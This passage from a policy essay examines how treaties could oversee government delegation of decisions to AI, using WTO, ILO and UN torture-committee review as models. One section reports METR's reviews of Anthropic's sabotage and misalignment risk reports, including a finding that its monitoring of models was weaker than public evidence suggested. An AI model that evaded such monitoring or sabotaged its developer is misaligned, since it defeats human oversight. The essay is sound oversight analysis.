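The United States filed four counter-notifications against China between 2011 and 2016. The third concerned support for industries that China had singled out as strategic, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2016). The fourth concerned fishing. By then the United States had listed over 400 Chinese measures, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) reported. China answered that many of them were part of the guidance in its five-year plans, not subsidies, according to Steel Market Update (2016).

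The procedure puts omissions on the record but can't compel anyone to explain them. Any member may also put written questions to another about its subsidies. The rules call for an answer "as quickly as possible" but set no deadline, so many questions go unanswered for years. The United States first proposed fixed deadlines in 2011. By October 2023 it had weakened the proposal to voluntary deadlines, but China, India and Russia still objected. In 2024 it tried again with a longer voluntary deadline of 90 days. The U.S. Department of Commerce says China is the only member to refuse all questions about programmes missing from its own notifications. Those questions matter most when a government is suspected of leaving something out.

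Finding the omissions takes a lot of work. American officials search for Chinese measures, translate them and follow up references to documents that China has not published. In April 2020 they formally requested some of these documents, on fishing and semiconductors. China had agreed when it joined the WTO to answer such requests in writing within 45 days, but the United States was still waiting in January 2025. Few poorer countries could afford this kind of research.

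States could fairly easily add counter-notification to an agreement on delegation, and it would probably catch some large omissions. A rival might notice a public tender for software that scores tax returns, or a minister's speech about an automated visa office, but it would struggle to find out how often visa officers overrule the software. Subsidies are much easier for foreigners to detect than changes in how closely officials check software's output, because a subsidy usually needs a legal basis and a payment, and may later result in cheap steel.

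Rivals would also look only where they had something to gain. The United States has a clear reason to study Chinese support for semiconductors but little reason to study Chinese disability benefits. It would care a lot if Chinese laboratories handed their research decisions to AI, but laboratories make those decisions in private.

### Registers of AI in government

Several governments already publish information about their own use of AI, mostly under domestic rules. These disclosures are the closest thing so far to a test of self-reporting on delegation, and in some countries auditors, journalists or researchers have checked them against other evidence.

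The most revealing check on government disclosure comes from the Netherlands, which opened a public algorithm register in December 2022 without a general legal duty to use it. By late 2024 the register held several hundred entries, many from municipalities. That year the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government, asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public register.

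The organisations hadn't registered the other 95% when invited to, but they evidently knew about them, since they listed them when the auditors asked directly. Some had grounds not to register. Agencies may withhold systems used in criminal investigations, for example. But a gap this size suggests that many offices hadn't got round to registering or didn't think they had to.

Since February 2024, Britain has required central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. Departments can leave out tools on national security grounds. In November 2024, *The Guardian* found that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement took effect. The government published a batch of records the following month, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33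 in January 2025.

The British form is better than its record of use suggests. It has fields for how a tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it and how people review its output. But a department can describe that review with a sentence about trained staff, because the form doesn't require it to report what share of the tool's proposals staff change.

American federal agencies have had to compile yearly inventories of their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed them in December 2023. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about each use. The other inventories had gaps or errors, and a few entries turned out not to be AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, but the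 total does not show how much of the growth came from new AI and how much from better record-keeping. The public inventories omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Canada asks for more detail about fewer systems. Before a federal department uses software to make or support a decision about a member of the public, it has to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that sorts the system into one of four levels by its likely effects. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario compiled a list of 303 automated tools in Canadian government from sources such as news reports and access-to-information requests. The government had published fewer than 20 assessments.

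Much of that difference may be lawful. The Canadian rule doesn't cover national security systems, most tools that predate it, or software that takes no part in decisions about individuals. In late 2025, Canada published a broader register of more than 400 systems. It may well have been complying with the narrower rule all along, but compliance can reveal little about a government's AI use when the rule covers only a small part of it.

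Companies have their own reporting scheme under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree on how developers of advanced AI should behave. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published developers' answers to a common questionnaire. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD doesn't verify the answers. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

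The Hiroshima reports would add little to the oversight of delegation even if every answer were complete. The questions cover how developers test their models, manage risks and protect their systems. A developer can answer accurately without knowing whether loan officers at a bank that bought its model ever disagree with the model. The bank would have to report that, but the process doesn't cover banks.

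### Why governments leave things out

Suppose a country's report on delegation omits a system that ranks schoolchildren for extra tutoring. The education ministry may be hiding the system, may not know that a school district bought it, or may think that a ranking isn't a decision. Reviewers would see the same omission in each case, but the remedies are very different.

Many gaps in reporting probably come from ignorance, because central governments often don't know what their own regions and contractors do. When WTO members discussed the missing notifications in October 2026, they mentioned lack of capacity and difficulty coordinating at home. A trade ministry has to find out what every province gives to every industry, and the provinces may see no reason to help. The WTO invited 33 members to a November 2026 project to help them prepare notifications, but shortly beforehand only nine had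 indicated they would come.

Contractors make disclosure harder. Since 2010 American law has required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products come from mines that finance armed groups around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Kim and Davis, whose 2016 study Creamer and Simmons cite, found that companies with more dispersed supply chains were less likely to certify their products as free of such minerals. Many agencies likewise buy their software from suppliers that build on another company's AI model. A supplier might add an AI feature in a routine update, and the agency could start delegating decisions to it without having chosen to.

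Better forms can solve part of this problem. A separate page for each agency would let a ministry see which ones it has forgotten to ask. The ILO's new online form will let several officials work on the same report, which should help when different departments hold the information. But no form can recover a figure that nobody recorded, such as how often teachers changed the tutoring software's ranking. States would have to require such logs in their contracts and laws well before the first report is due.

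Of the causes of poor reporting, forms could do most to address disagreement over definitions. Bown and Hillman think governments notify subsidies poorly partly because they don't agree on what counts as one, so each reports at best what it considers a subsidy. The WTO's definition is hard to apply even for willing officials. For the November 2026 workshop, the WTO (2026) scheduled an exercise in which small groups of officials would try to identify the elements of a subsidy in a series of scenarios.

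A form can avoid some of these arguments by asking about facts instead of categories. If it says "List the systems that make decisions", a ministry can decide that its ranking software makes none and leave it out. The software would be harder to leave out if the form asked whether any software used in school support scores, ranks or recommends pupils, and for what share of them. The ministry should also have to write "none" where that is the answer, because a blank is ambiguous, while a teacher or a journalist might later disprove a false "none".

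Someone would still have to settle some disputes. The WTO has a standing group of five independent experts who can advise on whether a measure is a subsidy. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, no member, committee or dispute panel had asked for their advice by January 2025. An agreement on delegation would work better if its reviewers could rule on borderline systems without waiting for a request.

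Forms help least with deliberate concealment. Economists who study self-reporting within countries, such as Kaplow and Shavell, have argued that it works better when offenders who confess get lighter penalties than those who are caught. WTO members face nearly the opposite incentive, since an honest notification can help a rival prepare a case, while an omission may lead only to a question they can leave unanswered. An agreement on delegation could give governments a year to correct breaches they reported themselves, but not breaches that came out some other way. Governments would still have little reason to report if breaches rarely came out otherwise.

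Governments understood this weakness when they negotiated the convention on racial discrimination in 1965. Creamer and Simmons write that several, including Sweden, the Netherlands and France, considered state reports meaningless unless individuals could also submit complaints. Under the final text, each state could choose whether to accept such complaints.

Follow-up questions can at least help reviewers work out why a ministry didn't report something. If they ask about the tutoring software by name, a ministry that didn't know about it can find out, and one that reads the definition differently can explain why. A ministry that hasn't answered after four years may still be disorganised, but each unanswered reminder makes that explanation less plausible. However, reviewers can only ask about the software if they have already heard of it from someone other than the ministry.

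## What expert reviewers can and cannot establish

Even if the education ministry lists its tutoring software, or somebody tips off the reviewers, they still have to work out from an office in another country whether teachers or the software decide which pupils get help.

### How a committee reads a report

The ILO's Committee of Experts works almost entirely from documents. Each expert takes initial responsibility for a group of conventions and compares national law with the treaty text, which is the easiest check to make from Geneva.

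An agreement might require a person to have effective control over every refusal of a disability benefit. Suppose a government reports that it complies and attaches a statute saying that an authorised official shall determine each claim. An expert would notice fairly quickly that the statute doesn't require the official to read the file. The committee would probably start with an unpublished comment, called a direct request, asking how many claims an official decides in a day and how often she departs from the AI's proposal. If the government replied with its staff handbook, the committee would repeat the question in the next reporting cycle. It could also move the question into a published observation, where unions, journalists and other governments would see it.

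The committee also records improvements. It notes "with satisfaction" a change that a government has made in response to its comments, and "with interest" a step that might lead to one. Governments earn this praise more easily for new laws than for changes in practice, because they can send the committee the text of a law.

Repeating a question sometimes works, though it can take many years. In 1984 the British government banned trade unions at GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, and later dismissed staff who refused to leave their unions. Britain had ratified the ILO's main convention on the right to form a union, which allows exceptions for the police and armed forces but not for civilian intelligence staff. The ILO's experts repeatedly told the government that the ban conflicted with the convention. The government replied that a later convention let it exclude public employees who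 did highly confidential work, and it kept the ban. A newly elected Labour government lifted it in 1997.

Labour had promised to do so, and might have kept its promise even if the ILO had never commented. The experts contributed an independent legal opinion that unions and opposition politicians could cite for over a decade. Their job was made easier because ministers had announced the ban in Parliament and nobody disputed the facts. In Guatemala, by contrast, the experts had to ask several times to learn whether a decision letting children carry loads was still in force.

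Experts working from documents can therefore establish whether a law matches a treaty and catch figures that don't make sense together. If the invented benefits agency submitted its page of figures, they would see that two caseworkers were each approving more than 200 claims a day and ask how that was possible. But they couldn't tell whether the agency had run its blind sample honestly.

### Evidence from the torture committee

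The best evidence on whether expert review changes conduct comes from its use against torture. Like delegation to AI, torture is hard to review because the people responsible hide it and because it happens in many separate places, in this case police stations and prisons, often without any order from the ministers who answer to the reviewers.

Creamer and Simmons examined 154 parties to the Convention against Torture between 1988 and 2014. They measured conduct with scores developed by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. On his scale, zero is the average level of human rights protection across all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation. Monitors tend to apply stricter standards over time, which can hide real improvements, and Fariss's method corrects for this. The scores also cover killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, so they are only a rough measure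 of torture itself.

Countries that never reported started with better scores, but countries that went through even one or two reviews later overtook them. This alone proves little, because governments can choose whether to take part. A country with an independent human rights commission is more likely to report and may also treat prisoners better for reasons unrelated to the review.

Controlling for such differences, the usual remedy, can remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. For example, a review might persuade a government to set up a human rights commission, which then reduces torture. Controlling for the commission would exclude that reduction from the review's measured effect.

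To deal with this, Creamer and Simmons first estimated how likely each country was to undergo review in each year, given its wealth, population, political institutions, earlier protection scores and history with the committee. They then gave more weight to countries whose actual history of reviews was unlikely given these factors. In the simplest version of the method, the weight is one divided by the probability, so a country whose history had a 20% chance of occurring would count five times, and one whose history had an 80% chance would count 1.25 times. After weighting, the reviewed and unreviewed countries should be similar on every factor in the model, which makes review a more plausible explanation for any remaining difference between them.

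The researchers compared scores two years after each review. A single review was associated with a gain of 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and not distinguishable in some versions of the analysis. One additional review in a country's history was associated with a gain of about 0.235, and the statistical evidence for this gain was much stronger.

The improvement looks surprisingly large next to the changes Creamer and Simmons compare it with, though they call it modest. Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was purging authoritarian commanders from the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 over the same year, after the Orange Revolution. It is a little hard to believe that one more round of questions from a UN committee improves the treatment of prisoners as much as the first year after a revolution does.

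Some of the gain may come from differences that the data don't capture. For instance, a government that keeps returning to the committee may have a justice minister who would have cracked down on torture anyway. Creamer and Simmons tested how much this could matter by assuming that reviewed countries had a hidden advantage and recalculating the effect for advantages of different sizes. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level until the assumed advantage reached 0.1, and at 0.16 it was still significant at the looser 10% level.

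The study considers hidden differences unlikely to change its finding much, since the model already includes many signs of a government's capacity and values. However, 0.16 is less than Ukraine gained in a single year, and a determined minister might well produce a gain of that size. The study is decent evidence that repeated review helps, but much weaker evidence of how much.

### Why review might work at all

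The torture committee can't punish anyone, so Creamer and Simmons look for the explanation in domestic politics. They searched leading newspapers in 15 Latin American countries and found that coverage of the committee's reviews jumped in the year it reviewed a country. The press kept writing about the recommendations the following year.

Legislators used the recommendations too. In 2004 the committee told Argentina to create a national body that could inspect prisons. Little happened for eight years, until a UN subcommittee on torture visited in 2012. One senator then urged his colleagues to act quickly because the subcommittee would return, and Congress passed the law creating the body that year.

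Chile took almost as long. In 2009 the committee told it to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention, and President Michelle Bachelet sent Congress a bill within months. That bill never left the lower house. A second one, introduced in 2014, became law in 2016, but only after legislators dropped an article that would have barred amnesties and pardons for torturers.

Creamer and Simmons argue that the committee gave politicians who already wanted reform something authoritative to quote, much as the ILO's experts did over GCHQ. They don't claim that it caused these laws. The examples also concern compliance on paper, whereas the protection scores are meant to measure compliance in practice. The study doesn't examine whether any of these laws changed how police officers behaved.

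A committee on delegation would probably get less help from newspapers and legislators than one on torture, because a low override rate doesn't horrify people as torture does. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that domestic pressure may never develop if the public doesn't care about an issue. Decisions about disability benefits would have a better chance of drawing attention than decisions about research grants, because many families depend on the benefits and a wrongful refusal makes a good news story. Researchers can't yet repeat the study for delegation, because there is no established score for how much each country delegates.

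### Twenty jurists and less meeting time

If the benefit comes from repeated review, a committee has to be able to keep reviewing the same country, which is a problem for committees already short of time.

The ILO's 20 experts are mostly judges and law professors who do this work part-time. In an ordinary year they deal with well over a thousand government reports in a session of about three weeks, or more than 50 reports each. They can do this because ILO officials draft their comments. This works well for legal questions because an experienced official can compare a statute with a convention and leave only the difficult points to the experts. It would work less well for reports on delegation if each one included tables of override rates, test results and descriptions of software.

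The UN's human rights committees are in a worse position. They lost more than 30% of their meeting time in 2025, when the UN was short of cash. Suppose a committee with 150 member states used to review 20 of them a year. A 30% cut would reduce that to 14 and lengthen the average interval between reviews from seven and a half years to almost eleven.

AI could take over some of the reading. A model could compare a statute with the treaty, find figures that contradict last year's and draft the direct request, leaving the experts more time for harder questions. The experts would need to check that they were still reaching their own conclusions, for example by reading a random sample of reports without the model's draft. Faster reading wouldn't reveal information the government had left out.

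### What METR found with inside access

A committee on delegation would also need different members. Lawyers can see that a statute doesn't require anyone to read the file, but they might not realise that the errors an agency planted to test its reviewers were far too easy to spot, or that a log counted a corrected postcode as a changed decision. Statisticians and software engineers could catch these tricks if the government let them examine the tests and logs.

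The clearest recent example of technically skilled reviewers with inside access involves self-reports from a company instead of a government. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes reports on the risks its models pose. It has let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read versions that the public can't see.

In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read both the full and the redacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Its questions led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The following year, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The ILO's experts sometimes wait decades for a correction after such a finding, but Anthropic agreed to changes, and METR updated its review.

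The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) as low, up from very low in February.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert reviewer who had read only the public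 version would probably have overrated the monitoring.

This access was still fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, which was franker but still Anthropic's own account, and they had no independent evidence to check it against. Anthropic could also have redacted their review or stopped its publication, although it did neither.

METR went further in a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That situation is close to one of the hardest cases for an agreement on delegation, in which a laboratory hands its research decisions to AI. METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time reviewers inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal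 data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR for the work.

Access again affected what reviewers could establish. Anthropic's public report said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

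Even so, the reviewers could not measure the change precisely. Their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These figures describe the speed of research, which could double while people still chose every project. Reviewers assessing delegation would have to ask separately who chose the projects and whether anyone ever rejected the AI's suggestions.

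The public also had to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that most of the support for the conclusion was missing.

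### Two objections to relying on METR

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

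On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access to internal tools and systems close to that of its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported in Japan. Gyges's point about authority still holds, because Anthropic offered these terms and could presumably withdraw them. But METR published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, so a reviewer without legal power may still be useful. We shouldn't assume the arrangement would continue if a bad review threatened a product worth billions of dollars.

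In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that reviewers may not yet have much to verify. She points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In that situation, a reviewer's conclusion depends heavily on judgement, which outsiders can't assess if the evidence is secret.

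Cotra's objection applies less to much of delegation. Whether a model would seize control in some future situation is very uncertain, but ordinary statistics can measure how often caseworkers disagree with a model when they can't see its answer. Two teams that took separate samples from the same agency should get similar results. The objection applies more strongly to one-off decisions that nobody can sample, such as whether to build a factory.

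### What states would have to allow

For a state-level version of METR's access, reviewers would need to choose which agencies to examine and draw their own sample of files, since a government would naturally offer its best-run office. They would also need to question caseworkers without a manager present, and to run the blind-sample and planted-error tests themselves. The treaty would have to guarantee their access so that a government couldn't end it after an embarrassing finding.

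Such reviews would need a large staff. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. If reviewers spent that long on each of ten agencies per country, and 60 countries each came up for review every three years, they would have to examine 200 agencies a year, which would take about 120 full-time staff. By comparison, the ILO had about 40 officials preparing the experts' work on all its conventions in the mid-1990s. Spot checks on two agencies per country would take about 24 staff, which seems feasible, but most agencies would go unexamined in any given round.

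Governments would have several reasons to refuse reviewers access, some of them good. Disability files contain medical records. Details of the software that selects tax returns for audit would help people cheat. Suppliers may have written secrecy into their contracts. Governments would also worry about which countries the reviewers came from. Anthropic redacted evidence because it might help competing developers, and a government that regards AI as a source of national strength would be at least as wary of inspectors from a rival state. Anthropic also had an incentive to invite METR in, because it was urging other companies to accept embedded evaluators and wanted to show that the idea could work. A government that suspected its own agencies of breaking the agreement would have no such incentive.

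States do sometimes let reviewers visit. Parties to the OECD's anti-bribery convention allow teams from other member countries to visit and question their officials. The UN subcommittee that visited Argentina may enter prisons in any state that has accepted a separate protocol to the torture convention. In return, the subcommittee keeps its report on a visit confidential unless the government agrees to publish it or makes part of it public.

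The same bargain could get reviewers into benefits offices, but it would weaken the pressure that seems to make review effective, because newspapers and opposition politicians can't use a report they haven't read. For disability claims, a reasonable compromise is for reviewers to keep the files confidential and publish the figures, such as the result of the blind sample, which could embarrass a minister without exposing any claimant. It is harder to see what reviewers could publish about a national AI laboratory, since the government may want to hide from its rivals how far AI directs the research.

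## Who would speak for the people affected

Reviewers who can visit only a few agencies in each country need others to tell them which to choose and what to ask. In the ILO, these are mostly trade unionists and, less often, employers. Their evidence is a type of third-party submission, meaning information from anyone other than the government under review.

### What unions and employers do in the ILO

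Nunes Chaib (2017), in *Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations*, describes how each of the ILO's experts works alone during the first week of the annual session, reading governments' reports and the comments that unions and employers have sent on them. If a government's report left out how little time its caseworkers have for each file, their union could supply the figure, and the expert could then ask the government about it.

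Employers comment partly to answer the unions. The International Organisation of Employers tells its members that taking part may "help to neutralise comments filed by trade unions". Reviewers do need somebody to challenge a union that exaggerates. For instance, a delivery platform might be able to show that most of the accounts it closed belonged to people using stolen identities.

Unions and employers also question governments in public at the Conference Committee, which normally takes up about 25 of the experts' observations a year. In June 2026 it discussed forced labour in Turkmenistan. According to EEAS's *ILC114* (2026), the European Union thanked the government for cooperating, then cited the experts' comments and a report on the cotton harvest that the ILO had published that month. In neighbouring Uzbekistan, unions and campaign groups sent the ILO evidence of forced cotton picking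 for years before the government let the ILO monitor the harvest in 2013.

The employers' and workers' groups choose the cases together, so either can block the process. *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?* (La Hovary, 2015) examines a dispute between them that threatened the ILO's smooth functioning. The experts had read a right to strike into the convention on freedom of association, which doesn't mention strikes, and the employers said the experts had no authority to do so. In 2012 the two groups failed to agree on a list of cases, and the committee heard none that year. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent dispute would probably be over what counts as delegation.

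### Two ILO committees compared

The most direct evidence that third parties make a difference comes from *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (2025), a working paper by Ruofan Ma, a political scientist at Harvard. The paper compares the Committee of Experts with the Committee on Freedom of Association, which acts on complaints from unions and employers. The second committee accepts complaints against states that have never ratified the relevant conventions. It also accepts complaints from local unions when the state controls the national ones.

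Ma expects the two committees to have different effects because they learn different things. A government that knows reviewers can check only its laws has a reason to change its laws and nothing else. If unions can tell the reviewers what happens in factories and police stations, the government also has a reason to change what happens there.

The study covers 177 states from 1985 to 2012 and scores them on an index of 37 possible violations of the right to organise and bargain. Of these, 21 are violations in law, such as a ban on strikes, and 16 are violations in practice, such as the murder of union members. A general ban on unions takes ten points off a country's score, and most other violations take off one and a half or two. The best countries score 28.5 for law and 27.5 for practice.

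To estimate the effect of the Committee of Experts, Ma counted a state as under review once it had ratified both main conventions on unions and collective bargaining. Twenty-three states did so during the period. Ma matched each one with states that had not, using measures such as income, trade, democracy and human rights, and compared how their scores changed.

Ma used a different method to study the Committee on Freedom of Association, because a country can face several complaints at once and then none for years. Ma tested whether a country's score rose in the year after the committee issued a new report on it, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for trends common to all of them.

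| What Ma measured | Change in law | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Coming under the Committee of Experts | Gain for about four years, then not distinguishable from zero | Close to zero |
| Each new report by the Committee on Freedom of Association | +0.070 (standard error 0.032) | +0.113 (0.039) |
| The same, 1985–2002 only | +0.151 (0.048) | +0.126 (0.062) |
| The same, all years, without controls such as income and democracy | +0.027 (0.035) | +0.118 (0.028) |

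The result for practice hardly changes between versions, but the result for law disappears without the controls.

The gain of 0.113 points per report adds up over time. The average country faced about six complaints over the 28 years, and each stayed open for two or three years, with a report in most of those years. That comes to 12 to 18 reports, or a gain of 1.4 to 2 points. The index deducts 1.5 points when employers hire only people who stay out of unions, so the total gain is roughly equivalent to ending one such abuse.

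The size of the experts' effect on law is less clear. Ma gives it as 0.15 to 0.2 "standard error", presumably meaning standard deviations, which would be about one point. But Ma also compares it to the change when a country stops excluding industrial workers from unions, which is worth two points.

### Cambodia and China

Ma uses Cambodia to show how expert review can change the law. In 1999 the United States began offering Cambodia larger quotas for its clothing exports if it respected labour rights. Cambodia ratified both conventions that year, having shown little interest in them before. The ILO then drafted two decrees on unions and collective bargaining, and the government issued them in November 2001 with only minor changes. Cambodia's score for law was on average 6.76 points higher each year than that of a weighted mix of similar countries that had ratified neither convention. Its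 score for practice did not improve detectably, and in 2004 the international union federation complained to the ILO about the murder of two Cambodian union leaders.

The obvious alternative explanation is American money. Ma tests it by looking at Canada and Mexico after the North American trade agreement of 1994, which also had labour provisions but did not involve the ILO. Neither country's law improved. This is a weak test, since neither country was offered a bigger export quota for improving its labour laws.

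Ma uses China as an example of what complaints can do. China had ratified no convention on the right to organise, but a few weeks after the killings of June 1989, the international union federation complained to the Committee on Freedom of Association about the repression of workers. China called the complaint "blatant intervention" in its internal affairs. In private, the labour ministry's head of foreign affairs kept asking ILO staff how to respond. They advised him to supply as much information as possible, because the committee would otherwise reach its conclusions without him.

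By the time the case closed in 1992, China had supplied the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. Human Rights Watch and the union federation obtained the list, and Ma credits it with helping to free many of the activists. China was also trying to protect its trade with the United States in those years, so it is hard to know how much the complaint contributed to their release. The complaint more clearly gave outsiders names they had not had before.

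Ma also links later complaints to China's labour laws of 1994 and 2007. That link is weaker, because China had many reasons of its own to write labour laws for a market economy, and it still permits only one union federation.

### How much the comparison proves

Ma's first estimate measures ratification, and a government that ratifies a convention is usually doing other things too. It may have just changed its law to ratify, or it may have a new labour minister or a trade deal that depends on the result. Cambodia had such a trade deal and the ILO's help with drafting. Any of these could improve the law without comments from the experts.

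The estimate also leaves out most of the experts' work. Britain had ratified both conventions decades before 1985, so the estimate doesn't cover its decision to lift the union ban at GCHQ. With only 23 newly ratifying states, the estimate could easily have missed a small improvement in practice. Ma also studies the start of review, whereas Creamer and Simmons found the stronger evidence for repeated reviews of the same country.

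The second estimate has a different weakness. Unions complain after bad years, as they did about China in 1989, and a very bad year tends to be followed by a better one whether or not anybody complains. Some of the improvement attributed to the ILO may therefore have happened anyway. According to Ma, an unmeasured factor would have to account for about 47% of the unexplained variation in both the reports and practice to eliminate the result. That figure looks much too high, because the standard formula, applied to the published estimate and its standard error, gives roughly 7%.

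Ma did rule out some simpler problems. Because the index draws partly on ILO reports, it could have been linked to complaints automatically, but the pattern held when Ma removed violations that only the ILO had recorded. It also held when Ma excluded Latin America, where unions complain most.

The two estimates come from such different methods that they can't show how much better one committee works than the other. Ma finds an effect on practice in one case and none in the other, but doesn't test the difference.

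Another problem with Ma's explanation is that unions can comment to the Committee of Experts too. Ma describes a "virtual exclusion" of third parties from that committee's work, arguing that governments can choose which organisations to consult. But Nunes Chaib treats union and employer comments as a normal part of what the experts read, and unions can write to the ILO directly. The questionnaire in Ma's own appendix also asks governments to pass on what unions and employers have told them.

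Both committees hear from outsiders, but outsiders can start a case only in the Committee on Freedom of Association. They usually bring a specific wrong that a government can put right, such as a prisoner it could release. Ma also looked at 1,651 of the Committee of Experts' direct requests to governments and found no detectable improvement in law or practice after them. This doesn't prove that the requests are useless, because the committee probably sends more of them where things are going badly. But it suggests that an agreement on delegation should let outsiders open cases as well as comment on government reports.

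### What outside evidence revealed about Xinjiang

The experts' comments on Xinjiang, in western China, show how much they can do with outside evidence when a government denies the allegations. In September 2020 the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), which represents unions worldwide, told the experts that China was forcing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities to work. China had not yet ratified the ILO's conventions on forced labour, so the ITUC relied on two conventions that China had ratified, on employment policy and on discrimination at work.

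The experts set out both sides in their 2022 report, excerpted in Save Uyghur Campaign's *ILO Deeply Concerned By China's Labor Policies Regarding Uyghurs*. The ITUC alleged that camps held some 1.8 million people and that officials had moved at least 80,000 workers to factories elsewhere in China, threatening those who refused with detention. In 2021 it added testimony from a public database with records of 35,236 people. The government called the allegations "untrue and politically motivated", said people took the jobs voluntarily, and cited its own surveys of what workers wanted.

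The experts relied on what China had published and did not try to decide who was right about the numbers. A regional decision of October 2018 told "vocational" centres to carry out ideological education and promote the "ideological conversion" of the people in them. It also made companies and trade unions responsible for "de-radicalization". A government white paper of 2019 said that some of the people in the centres had caused no actual harm and did not need to be sentenced. The experts found that the two documents together authorised detention without trial in order to change people's beliefs.

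On this basis the experts expressed "deep concern" and asked China to repeal those duties and change the purpose of the centres. The experts knew where to look from the unions' submission, and the government could hardly claim that foreigners had invented the contents of its own white paper.

The experts could not learn from the documents how many people were in the centres, or whether a particular factory worker had been free to refuse. That would have taken a visit and people willing to talk. In June 2022 the International Labour Conference "deplored the use of all repressive measures against the Uyghur people", as quoted by the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region (2023). But it decided on a "technical advisory mission" to China rather than a higher-level investigation, according to Al Arabiya's *International Labor Organization orders mission to China over labor abuse charges*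 (2022).

Outside evidence can also give a lopsided picture. The experts' report of February 2025 recorded union allegations of two separate systems of forced labour, one based on detention and the other on moving "surplus" rural workers into jobs chosen by the state. The ITUC estimated that the second had reached up to 630,000 people in Tibet by 2024. Adrian Zenz, a researcher at an American anti-communist foundation, told Voice of America that the 2022 report had wrongly blamed the camps for all the forced labour. This is a little harsh, as the 2022 report did describe the transfer of workers to distant factories. Still, the transfers had kept growing in the more than four years since the ITUC's first submission. UN human rights experts were still alarmed about them in January 2026, according to *UN experts alarmed by China forced labour allegations*, and China still denied any coercion.

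There would probably be less evidence about delegation than there was about the camps. The ITUC could draw on people who had been in the camps and knew what had happened to them, and the camps were large enough for researchers to see them grow. A benefits office looks the same from outside whether or not its staff read the files. Published documents could still help. For example, a ministry may announce that its new system has cut the time per claim from an hour to two minutes. The experts could then ask about that, much as they asked about "ideological conversion".

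### Whose interests unions and employers would represent

Unions could speak for some of the people affected by AI decisions. Couriers notice when software changes their pay or their orders, and Convention No. 193 entitles their representatives to some information about it. But people refused a disability benefit often have no union to turn to, even if they find out that AI was involved. If a cabinet office asks an AI system which of three hospitals to close and follows its advice, nobody outside the office will know that it used AI.

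The ILO's arrangement also works partly because employers and unions want different things, so each has a reason to expose what the other would leave out. Their disagreement may be less useful for overseeing delegation. Employers often gain from delegation, since software is cheaper than staff. Unions want to protect jobs, which is different from protecting human judgement. The benefits agency could probably satisfy its union by keeping all 60 caseworkers, even if all 60 approved whatever the AI proposed. A union might also oppose a tool that helps social workers make better decisions and leaves them fully in charge, because it expects the tool to eliminate jobs later.

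Unions and employers have already begun to bargain over AI in the ILO. According to *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), by the global union federation IndustriALL, unions got a reference to gender bias in AI systems into the conference's conclusions on equality, although employers had argued that the subject belonged only in the talks on platform work. The conference also agreed to hold a meeting of experts on AI and social dialogue, the ILO's name for talks between governments, employers and unions. Nobody at such a meeting would speak for the benefit claimant unless a union or a government chose to.

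### Other people who might speak up
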